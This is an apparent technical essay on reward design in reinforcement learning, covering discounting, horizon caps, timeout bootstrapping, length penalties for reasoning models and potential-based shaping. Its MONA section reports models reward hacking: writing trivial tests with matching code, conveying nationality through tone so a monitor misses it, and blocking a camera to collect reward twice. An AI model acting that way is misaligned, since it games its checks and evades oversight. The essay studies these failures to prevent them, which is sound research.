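Training on the long-run average reward per step also keeps the objective finite, and it needs no γ, but it makes the problem worse for a goal that is rewarded only once. A courier that earns 100 for delivering and nothing afterwards averages 100/N over N steps, which tends to 0 as N grows. Any bonus with a positive long-run average beats that, even if the delivery is worth a million. Without the bonus, a courier that delivers late and one that abandons the parcel both score 0.

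The average works much better in the variant where each handover returns the courier to the waypoint with a new parcel. Delivering then scores higher than waiting if the bonus is below 1.96 per step, compared with a limit of 0.73 for a single discounted delivery. Restarting also helps a discounted courier. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, an endless series of deliveries is worth about 151, against 100 for waiting.

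But an average also favours speed, which can change how the agent reaches the goal. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a robot that returns to its starting point and receives a bonus each time it reaches the goal. They prove that the best route for a single trip remains the best on average only if the bonus lies between certain limits. If the bonus is too small, the robot does better in a loop that incurs little penalty and never reaches the goal. If it is too large, the robot may switch to a route that is shorter but incurs a larger penalty, to collect the bonus more often.

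Suppose a shortcut reduces the courier's trip from 51 steps to 41 but damages the parcel, at a cost of 15. For a single undiscounted delivery, the shortcut is always worse. Averaged per step, a delivery reward of G is worth G/51 by the safe route and (G − 15)/41 by the shortcut. With b = 1, the courier leaves the waypoint only if G exceeds 51, and it takes the shortcut if G exceeds 76.5. With the original reward of 100, it would damage every parcel.

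### Short horizons by design

Some methods deliberately keep the horizon short and put information about the distant future into the reward. Tessler and Mannor's method, reward tweaking, learns a second reward function during training. The discounted total of the new rewards has to rank the agent's past runs in the same order as the undiscounted total of the original rewards. Such a function always exists for γ above 0, because dividing the reward at each step t by γᵗ cancels the discount. For a courier with γ = 0.95 that sets off at once, this division would raise the delivery reward from 100 to about 1,300.

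On Hopper, reward tweaking raised the average score at γ = 0.99 from about 3,200 to about 3,400, with five training runs per setting. It also helped at lower discount factors, though results varied more between runs. It did not reduce the instability above 0.99, and it needed much more computing time. It also does not prevent crowding out. Because it restores the undiscounted comparison, every waiting bonus regains its full value along with the delivery, and the courier goes back to waiting for as long as it can.

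Short horizons have a better record when a person gives the reward. Knox and Stone studied agents that learn only from a human trainer's approval and disapproval. Trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, so in a task that ends at a goal, an agent with a high discount factor can earn more by repeating loops that collect praise, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", than by finishing. Earlier projects with human trainers had used discount factors as low as 0.7, and in one case 0, whereas designers who program the reward rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone's experiments supported the low values for tasks with a goal. When they turned simple tasks into continuing ones, much like giving the courier a new parcel, agents could also learn with longer horizons.

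A very low γ can work when a trainer praises steps towards the goal, even though it guarantees waiting in the courier example. Unlike the waypoint bonus, the trainer's praise reflects a judgement about where the step leads, so the agent can go by the next reward alone.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, presents a safety method that trains the agent to increase only the reward for the current step, as if γ were 0. An overseer, either a person or another model, adds to this reward a rating of how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

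Daniel Filan, interviewing one of the researchers for the podcast AXRP (2025), compared reward tampering to an investment, because the agent does something unrewarding now to collect a high reward later. Under myopic training, the agent gets no credit for the investment unless the overseer happens to approve of it. Similarly, a boat heading for the CoastRunners lagoon would get no credit for the targets it would later hit there.

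The courier is harder to fix, because it receives its bonus in the same step in which it waits. Suppose the overseer rates each action by the delivery reward still to come. Waiting leaves that reward at 100 and adds a bonus of 1, for a total of 101, while setting off gets 100. The courier therefore waits, and it faces the same choice at the next step. To prevent this, the overseer would have to lower its rating of waiting by more than the bonus. This is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' account of the method, which removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, where at least two actions together produce a high return that none of them could produce alone, but not the incentive for single undesired actions that are rewarded immediately.

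*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as repeated checks that an empty list gives an empty list, and then code that always returned an empty list. It scored well in training but badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but higher on those tests.

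In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the rewritten applications conveyed nationality through their tone. For example, the model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. The model trained with MONA did not base its decisions on nationality, and it reached about the best score possible without doing so.

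The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on every other step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from the original project's released training data, so they are not an independent replication. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and collected twice in 91.5 percent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

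In this grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With perfect ratings, one step was enough, and longer horizons brought back the camera-blocking. When they added noise to the ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without blocking, so the designer again has to find the range that works. A longer horizon does not always bring a higher return. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. It takes the first path, which has the higher total, when it looks one step ahead, the second when it looks two steps ahead, and the first again when it looks three steps ahead.

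MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. They developed MONA for later systems whose reward hacking people might be unable to detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring should be tried first. They also do not claim that MONA rules out reward hacking, since a model may pick up a habit of planning from something other than the rewards.

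MONA depends heavily on where its ratings come from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater with a frozen model that completed each application, and used the outcome as the rating. The hidden signals returned, because the model being trained learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. One of Tessler and Mannor's reward-tweaking constructions adds to each reward 1 − γ times what the best policy would go on to collect. At γ = 0, this is essentially the ideal rating in MONA. The important difference is that reward tweaking learns its values from the results of the agent's own runs, a kind of evidence MONA has to exclude.

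A practical overseer would also make mistakes. Heath replaced the perfect ratings in Camera Dropbox with those of simple trained classifiers. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little opportunity to push in two, so the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence that learned ratings are safe.

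## Setting a horizon cap

A horizon cap ends every episode after a fixed number of steps, N. This limits the total reward from any term that is bounded per step, even without discounting. However, the courier with 200 steps still earned more by delivering at the last moment than by delivering immediately. The table compares four caps for the undiscounted courier with b = 1.

| Cap in steps | Deliver at once | Wait throughout | Wait, then deliver on the last step |
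|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | not possible |
| 51 | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 129 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 249 |

A courier that knows how much time is left can wait for N − 51 steps, set off, and hand over the parcel on the last step. Its return is

$$b\,(N-51) + 100$$

With any positive bonus and any cap above 51 steps, waiting beats delivering immediately. A smaller bonus reduces the courier's gain from waiting but doesn't shorten the wait.

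Delivering at the last moment leaves no room for error. Suppose some trips take 10 steps longer than usual and the courier can't tell which. Leaving 10 steps earlier forfeits 10 in bonuses but secures the 100 for delivery on the slow trips, so it is worthwhile only if more than one trip in ten is slow. If one trip in 20 is slow, the best policy is to leave at the last moment and lose one parcel in 20.

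### Hiding the clock

If the courier has no memory and its observations don't include the time, its first step at the waypoint looks the same as its thirtieth. A policy that always acts alike in the same state must then either leave at once or wait until the cap. In the table above, leaving wins with a cap of 80 steps, and waiting wins with a cap of 200. For delivery to win, the cap has to be long enough for the trip and short enough to keep the total bonus below the delivery reward:

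$$51 \le N < \frac{100}{b}$$

With b = 1, any cap from 51 to 99 steps works. With b = 0.4, the range extends to 249 steps, and with b above about 1.96 no cap works.

Hiding the clock is a weak safeguard, because a policy that randomizes its actions can delay without knowing the time. Under the 80-step cap, a courier that leaves the waypoint with probability 1/8 at each step waits 7 steps on average and has an expected return of about 105, although it misses the deadline in nearly 2 percent of episodes. A policy with memory can count the steps. Other observations can reveal the time, such as the distance a robot has covered since the start.

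### When the time limit is part of the task

Learning is also harder when the agent can't see how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that if the task itself lasts for a fixed time, the agent's observation should include the time remaining. The same position may be worth a lot with 100 steps left and nothing with two, and a learner that can't tell these situations apart settles on an inaccurate average. In the paper's smallest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step, so the best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this, but for one that doesn't, the best feasible policy is never to jump.

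Pardo and colleagues tested the standard training algorithm PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. The version without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off when γ was 0.99, and its performance often collapsed when γ was 1.

In 300-step episodes on Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward just before time ran out, gaining distance and then falling. Without a clock and with γ = 1, an agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive, so neither setup works for a designer who wants steady hopping.

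In another of their tasks, a car stuck in a slow queue could overtake, but each attempt carried a 10 percent chance of a collision that ended the episode. The agent with a clock learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left and the distance to the exit. This is correct for the task as written, because a car that can no longer reach the exit in time loses nothing by crashing. A designer who adds a clock should check what the system can gain by taking risks near the end.

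### When a timeout is only an interruption

Some tasks have no natural end, and designers cut them into episodes only to give the agent more varied experience. For these, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the agent learn as if the episode had continued. Many algorithms keep an estimate V of the future return from each state and adjust it towards a target, y, built from the next reward and the estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The target they recommend is

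$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. With this target, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, an agent trained on 50-step episodes reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than one that treated timeouts as endings.

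For the courier, however, the same target removes the cap's protection. With γ = 0.99, b = 1, a cap of 80 steps and a hidden clock, waiting throughout is worth 55.2 and delivery 60.5 if a timeout counts as a true ending, so the courier delivers. If the code bootstraps at the timeout, the value of waiting satisfies V = 1 + 0.99V. This restores the endless-horizon value of 100, and the courier waits. Without discounting, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution, and the estimate keeps rising. Episodes still stop after 80 steps, so the training log would show an undiscounted return of 80 when the courier could have earned 100.

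A reviewer should find the code that computes the target. Current versions of Gymnasium return two separate flags at each step, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a timeout. If the code stops bootstrapping on either flag, it treats the cap as a real ending. If it stops only on "terminated", the reward has to be safe over an endless horizon. The reviewer should also check the environment, because a wrapper around it may report timeouts as true endings. Pardo and colleagues had to remove such a wrapper and change PPO's code. On their project page, they recommend Tonic, a library whose agents support both a clock and bootstrapping at timeouts.

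A small test can confirm how the code treats the cap. The reviewer trains the value estimate on an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 per step, a cap of 10 steps and γ = 0.99. The estimate will climb towards 100 if the code bootstraps past the cap, and stay below 10 if the code treats the cap as a real ending. If the courier's parcels really have a deadline, the estimate should stay below 10.

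### Token limits in language models

When developers train a language model to reason, each step is one token (a word or part of a word). They often use no discount and score only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 15,000. The token limit is then the only bound on length, and a model that reaches it before answering usually earns nothing.

A length limit alone does little to counter a reward for longer answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a bonus proportional to answer length to the reward for correctness. By step 54 of training, 52.9 percent of answers were overrunning the limit and being cut off, instead of ending just short of it. Xin and colleagues avoided this with a length reward that peaks at half the limit and then falls, reaching −1 at the limit. Moving the peak to 40, 60 or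 80 percent of the limit changed average accuracy by less than 1.5 points, but when they moved it to the limit itself, answers overran again.

Answers can also grow to the limit without any bonus for length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained two models with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Both models' answers grew until they reached the limit, and accuracy fell, at times almost to zero. The share of answers that exceeded the limit then levelled off below 100 percent, which suggests that the limit had begun to act as a length penalty, but only after accuracy had fallen.

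### Penalties near the limit

Giving cut-off answers a bad score penalizes sound reasoning that ran too long as heavily as nonsense. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two remedies on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One remedy, leaving cut-off answers out of the training update, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 percent. But the model can't learn to be brief from answers left out of the update.

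The other remedy is a penalty that starts before the limit. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent. The researchers added the changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the changes before it.

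Within the limit, the penalty never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, since a correct answer that only just fits gets about 0 and a short wrong one gets −1. But it can favor giving up on a hard question. An attempt that uses almost the whole limit gets about 0 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, so a quick wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below one half. The courier faced the same choice when a high penalty per step made abandoning the parcel attractive.

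*Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model by Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), uses a penalty that depends on the other answers to the same question. If an answer has length ℓ, and the shortest and longest answers in its group have lengths ℓ_min and ℓ_max, then its length reward is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The shortest answer gets 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5, and the length reward stays in this range however long the answers become. A wrong answer never gets more than 0, so the model can't collect the reward with short wrong answers. Du and colleagues found that the length reward slowed learning early on, so they switched it on later. In a further phase that combined it with a lower token limit, the model reached 60.8 percent on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. They did not test the length reward separately, so how much it contributed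 to that result is unknown.

Well-chosen training settings may matter more than the form of the penalty. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 attempts earned no reward on about half of the questions, mostly because the attempts were too long. So they changed how the algorithm scales rewards, allowed it to reinforce unlikely words more strongly, and dropped questions on which all attempts scored the same. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. With these settings, more elaborate penalties only traded accuracy against length. The plain cutoff also took less compute, because generation could stop at 4,000 tokens.

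### Length control in 2026

Some length penalties have a smaller effect. *The Halt Vector* (2026) tested budgets for individual problems and a single penalty for all problems, and answers became at most 6 percent shorter. The single penalty did better than all the elaborate budgets. The paper's explanation is that one reward for a 5,000-token answer gives the model very little information about where it should have stopped. The cutoff that Liu and colleagues used may have worked better because it was well below the model's usual length, so on many questions the model could earn a reward only by finishing sooner.

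Another approach gives the model a reason to finish early. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) sets several problems at once with a shared token limit, for example three problems and 5,120 tokens. There is no penalty for using tokens within the limit, but a model that spends too many on the first problem may not have enough left to solve the last. The paper reports that this works substantially better than explicit length penalties. A courier with three parcels and a single deadline would have a similar reason to hurry, provided the deadline was tight and a delivery was worth more than the waiting it replaced.

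Designers can also make the penalty adjust automatically. *LACONIC* (2026) treats a token budget as a constraint and changes the penalty's weight during training. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. This controls the average, so single answers still need a hard limit. Other methods penalise length less on hard questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one that estimates difficulty from how often the model's own attempts succeed. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) checks the answer at several points. It rewards extra tokens only if they turn a wrong answer into a right one, and gives a negative reward if they turn a right answer into a wrong one.

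Telling a model its token budget is the closest equivalent to giving it a visible clock. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) put a target such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens in the prompt and subtracted an amount from the reward in proportion to the distance from that target. This lets users choose how long the model thinks, but it penalises finishing early. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens loses as much reward as one of 7,000, so a model that has already solved the problem gets more reward by continuing to write until it reaches the target.

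### Tasks that need more steps

A cap that is too short can leave the repeatable term as the only reward the agent can earn. If the courier's address is 90 steps away and the cap is 80, no policy can deliver, and the highest-scoring policy waits for all 80 steps. A designer therefore has to make the cap long enough for the longest task that matters, but this gives the agent more time to wait during every shorter task.

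Language models show the same trade-off. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to reason before making decisions, compared different token budgets beyond which longer reasoning is penalized. A 512-token budget roughly halved the reasoning but cut accuracy on one measure to 52.9 percent, compared with 61.7 percent with no length penalty. Without the penalty, however, about a third of answers ran into the 4,096-token limit. The project chose a 3,072-token budget, which lowered that share to about a tenth. When Liu and colleagues trained a stronger model with a 6,000-token cutoff, its average answer length fell by more than half, but its AIME score dropped from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. They blamed the drop on training data that was too easy for the model, and reversed it by combining the model's weights with those of the original, which made answers somewhat longer.

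With a fixed amount of training, a longer limit can give worse results. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens did better than models with limits of 4,000 and 16,000. The 16,000-token model probably needed more training to use the extra room. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) started at 8,000 tokens, partly to cut short the long gibberish that an untrained model produces, and then raised the limit in stages to 20,000. A designer can check whether a limit still matters by logging the share of answers it cuts off. In *PAEC* (2026), that share started at about a tenth and soon fell to a low level.

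Raising the limit after training may not help. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that many models accept very long inputs, up to 262,144 tokens in one case, but almost never reason for more than 16,000 tokens, probably because their training stopped there. Du and colleagues avoided tying the length of an answer to the compute needed for one round of training. When an answer reached the round's token limit, they saved the unfinished text and let the model continue it in the next round.

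## Paying for progress instead of position

Discount factors and horizon caps limit how much reward the courier can collect by waiting, but they still let it collect some. A designer can instead reward the courier for getting closer to the address, so that standing still earns nothing. This works only if the courier loses as much reward for moving away as it gained for moving closer.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

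Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between positions, forward or backward, loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal returns 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Going straight to the goal returns 106, but an agent that goes forward and back 107 times earns more, and it can continue without end. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each backward move, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

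The mistake is just as damaging with current algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO to cross a small grid to a goal. One condition rewarded every increase in closeness to the goal and ignored every decrease. Increases and decreases are equal over any closed loop, so the agent collects a bonus equal to half the total movement toward and away from the goal. Going back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever yields a discounted return of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, about as much as reaching the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

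### Adding the discounted change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of the repair. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how far along the task is. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

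The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the first few are

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \cdots$$

Each state in between contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and with the same power of γ both times. These cancel, and the discounted total of the extra rewards comes to

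$$-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

The second term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. If the task never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it. From a given starting state, the addition therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

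The same argument applies from any later state. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. The extra reward changes this to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change. Klassen notes that the result also covers near-optimal policies, since a policy whose return is 5 below the best without shaping is also 5 below the best with it.

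Let the courier's potential be its position along the route, measured in steps from 0 at the waypoint to 50 at the door. The potential returns to 0 when the episode ends. The table compares using this potential with giving a bonus of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for steps back. In both cases, delivery earns 100, there is no discounting, and the episode ends after 200 steps.

| Behaviour | Bonus for steps forward only | Change in potential |
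|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 150 | 100 |
| Stand still at the waypoint | 0 | 0 |
| Walk a step out and back until the cap | 100 | 0 |
| Walk to the door and stop | 50 | 0 |
| Walk out and back 74 times, then deliver | 224 | 100 |

With the potential, every run that delivers returns 100 and every other run returns 0, as if the designer had rewarded only delivery. But the feedback comes earlier, because the courier earns 1 for each step along the road. At the handover it earns a net 50, receiving the 100 and giving back the 50 it has collected. In a ceiling table, such a term adds a constant. It also gives the courier no reason to hurry, so the designer still needs a discount factor or a small penalty per step.

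The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when the designer's original reward is bad. If the waypoint bonus of 1 remains and γ is 0.99, waiting forever still has a higher return than delivering, whatever potential is added, so the progress reward has to replace the waypoint bonus.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Bahrpeyma (2026), explains that the result concerns additions that depend only on the current transition, and that it applies when the designer wants a guarantee without assuming anything about how the environment works or what the task's rewards are. For any such addition of another form, there is a task in which it changes the optimal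 policy.

Other bonuses can therefore be safe in a particular task. With γ = 0.98, a waypoint bonus of 0.5 left delivery as the courier's best choice for addresses up to 68 steps away. A designer can safely keep that bonus only if they know that no address is farther away. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. It vibrates against the ball and never shoots. The reward functions that language models wrote in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also lack the guarantee, because they leave out the discount correction and include terms such as penalties for stagnation.

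The theorem doesn't cover bonuses that depend on the history of the episode, but some of these can be made safe in another way. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) train agents to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a key, and give a bonus λ for completing a relevant subtask such as going to the ball. Citing the bicycle example, they reward each subtask at most once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task at step N, they also subtract every bonus it has collected. For a bonus from step t they subtract λγ^(t−N), slightly more than λ, so that the two cancel after discounting. An agent that fails the task keeps its bonuses, so the designer has to choose λ small enough that completing subtasks without finishing the task never earns more than finishing it.

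### The potential at the end of an episode

The cancellation in the proof leaves a term for the final state, and many potential functions give that state a nonzero value. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can reverse the agent's choice. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter one of two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second goal, but with the potentials left in, it receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it chooses the first for any γ above about 0.101.

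Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. That only shifts the problem back a step, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because the agent ran out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

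Suppose the designer raises the courier's potential to 3 for each step covered and sets it to zero on delivery, but forgets the cap. A courier that walks to the door and stops there keeps 150 when time runs out. One that delivers the parcel loses the 150 and receives 100, so the courier learns to stop at the door without delivering.

Sources disagree about what the potential should be when an episode reaches a time limit. Grześ requires it to be zero, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential because they don't count a timeout as a terminal state. The right rule depends on the training code. The potential has to be zero if the code treats the time limit as a true ending, but it should stay if the code bootstraps past the limit. Shaping lowers the value of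 every state by its potential, so the value estimate for the last state already subtracts the potential, and setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

Some designers deliberately keep the final potential in the reward. *Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, adds a quarter of the final potential to the reward for passing. A run that passes earns 1.25, and one that completes the work but never submits it earns 0.25. Every passing run still scores higher than every failing one. When every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, but the final potential ranks them by how far they got.

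That ranking doesn't determine which strategy training favours when success is uncertain. Suppose one strategy passes with probability p and otherwise achieves nothing, while another always completes almost all of the task but never passes. If failed runs earn only the potential, the first strategy averages 1.25p and the second almost 0.25, so training favours the second whenever p is below about 0.2. *Tev* acknowledges that such reversals are possible and derives bounds on when they occur.

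### Leaving out the discount factor

A designer who wants to pay for progress may simply write Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting this is correct. With γ below 1 it differs from the safe form by a payment for position:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The courier now receives (1 − γ)Φ for every step it stays in the same state. With γ = 0.99 and a potential Φ of 3 per step covered, it earns an extra 1.5 per step by standing at the door, which is more than the original waypoint bonus.

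The logs would not show this reward, because the plain difference is zero whenever the courier stands still. The correct form subtracts 1.5 for each step the courier stands at the door, and over time these deductions cancel everything it earned on the way. Without them, a courier that stops at the door forever has a discounted return of 118.5, and one that delivers has 88.2. With the correct form, the returns are 0 and 60.5. If the potential had risen by less than 2 per step toward the door, delivery would have had the higher return even with the error, so the designer might not notice the error until somebody increased the potential's scale.

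The correct form can look wrong, which makes the error more tempting. Müller and Kudenko point out that a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward when the potential is already high. If the courier's potential equals the number of steps covered and γ is 0.99, a step forward earns 0.99 at the start of the route, zero after 99 steps, and a slightly negative reward after that. On a long route, a designer could see the courier losing reward for walking in the right direction and delete γ to fix the apparent mistake.

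With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to the goal, the signs are reversed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scale their potential to −1 at the start, so an agent that stands still there receives 0.01 per step under the correct form. Over a full episode of 324 steps, the undiscounted sum in the log would be 3.24, but the discounted return gives the agent no incentive to stand still.

A reviewer can check the discounting and the final potential without training anything. For any recorded episode, the discounted shaping rewards should sum to −Φ(s₀) if the episode truly ended, and to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) if a timeout cut it off.

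Bahrpeyma's review explains that when potentials change during training, the guarantee survives if the agent gives back the same potential on leaving a state that it received on arriving. Many algorithms store old transitions and learn from them again. If the code updates the potential of the state the agent arrived in but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel.

### Loop neutrality and an agent that stalls

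*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in potential to train agents on long visual tasks. For example, an agent may have to read text on several images and later say which image contained a certain word. It sees one image at a time, so it has to save notes along with their source. Each task is a graph of subgoals, and a checking program counts a subgoal as verified only if the evidence for it is valid and all its prerequisites are verified too. The potential is the share of subgoals verified so far, plus some credit for retrieving the right notes. The reward for an action is the change in potential, minus a penalty if the action is an error.

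The paper proves that no other kind of progress payment avoids rewarding loops. Let F(φ, ψ) be the payment when the potential goes from φ to ψ. The payment is loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence that returns to the potential where it began. Chen and colleagues show that this is true exactly when

$$F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

for some function h. If F has this form, the terms cancel around any loop, as in the earlier proof. For the other direction, define h(x) as F(0, x), the payment for going from 0 to x. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back is also a loop, so the return trip must pay −h(x). Finally, going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 gives

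$$h(\varphi) + F(\varphi,\psi) - h(\psi) = 0$$

and rearranging this gives the formula. In the same way, a walker who returns to the foot of a hill has gained no height, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the comparison exact for discounted rewards by treating potential shaping as the gradient of a potential.

Loop neutrality also applies to useful loops. A full lap of the CoastRunners course ends where it began, so if the potential depended only on the boat's position, the lap would earn as little as a circle in the lagoon. The potential also has to include the number of laps completed.

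Chen and colleagues compare their reward with a cumulative one, which adds the current potential at every step. In a task with ten equal subgoals, one of which is the final answer, and a limit of 32 steps, an agent that verifies the other nine on the first step and then stalls has a potential of 0.9 throughout. Its cumulative reward is 32 × 0.9 = 28.8. An agent whose potential rises evenly to 1 on the last step collects only 16.5. Rewarding the change in potential instead gives 0.9 to the agent that stalls and 1 to the one that finishes.

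The comparison is between fast stalling and slow completion, but an agent that could verify nine subgoals on the first step could also answer on the second. If reward continued to accumulate until step 32, answering on the second step would yield 31.9, more than stalling would. If the answer ended the episode, the agent would receive only 1.9. As with the courier, the incentive to stall is strongest when success ends the reward.

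All versions of the agent in the experiment started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and had the same training budget. Strict completion means the agent verified every subgoal, including the answer.

| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 test episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Incremental | 25.8% | 15.5% |

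On the 500 episodes, the incremental reward beat the cumulative one by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 5.6. The interval accounts for the choice of test episodes but not for how much the result would vary if the models were trained again. The held-out gain of 3.5 points amounts to seven episodes.

The advantage over having no progress reward is less clear, amounting to ten of the 500 episodes. Across those 500, the agent without a progress reward verified a larger share of subgoals than the agent with one, 54.1 percent against 51.8. On the held-out episodes it verified a smaller share, 33.6 percent against 36.3.

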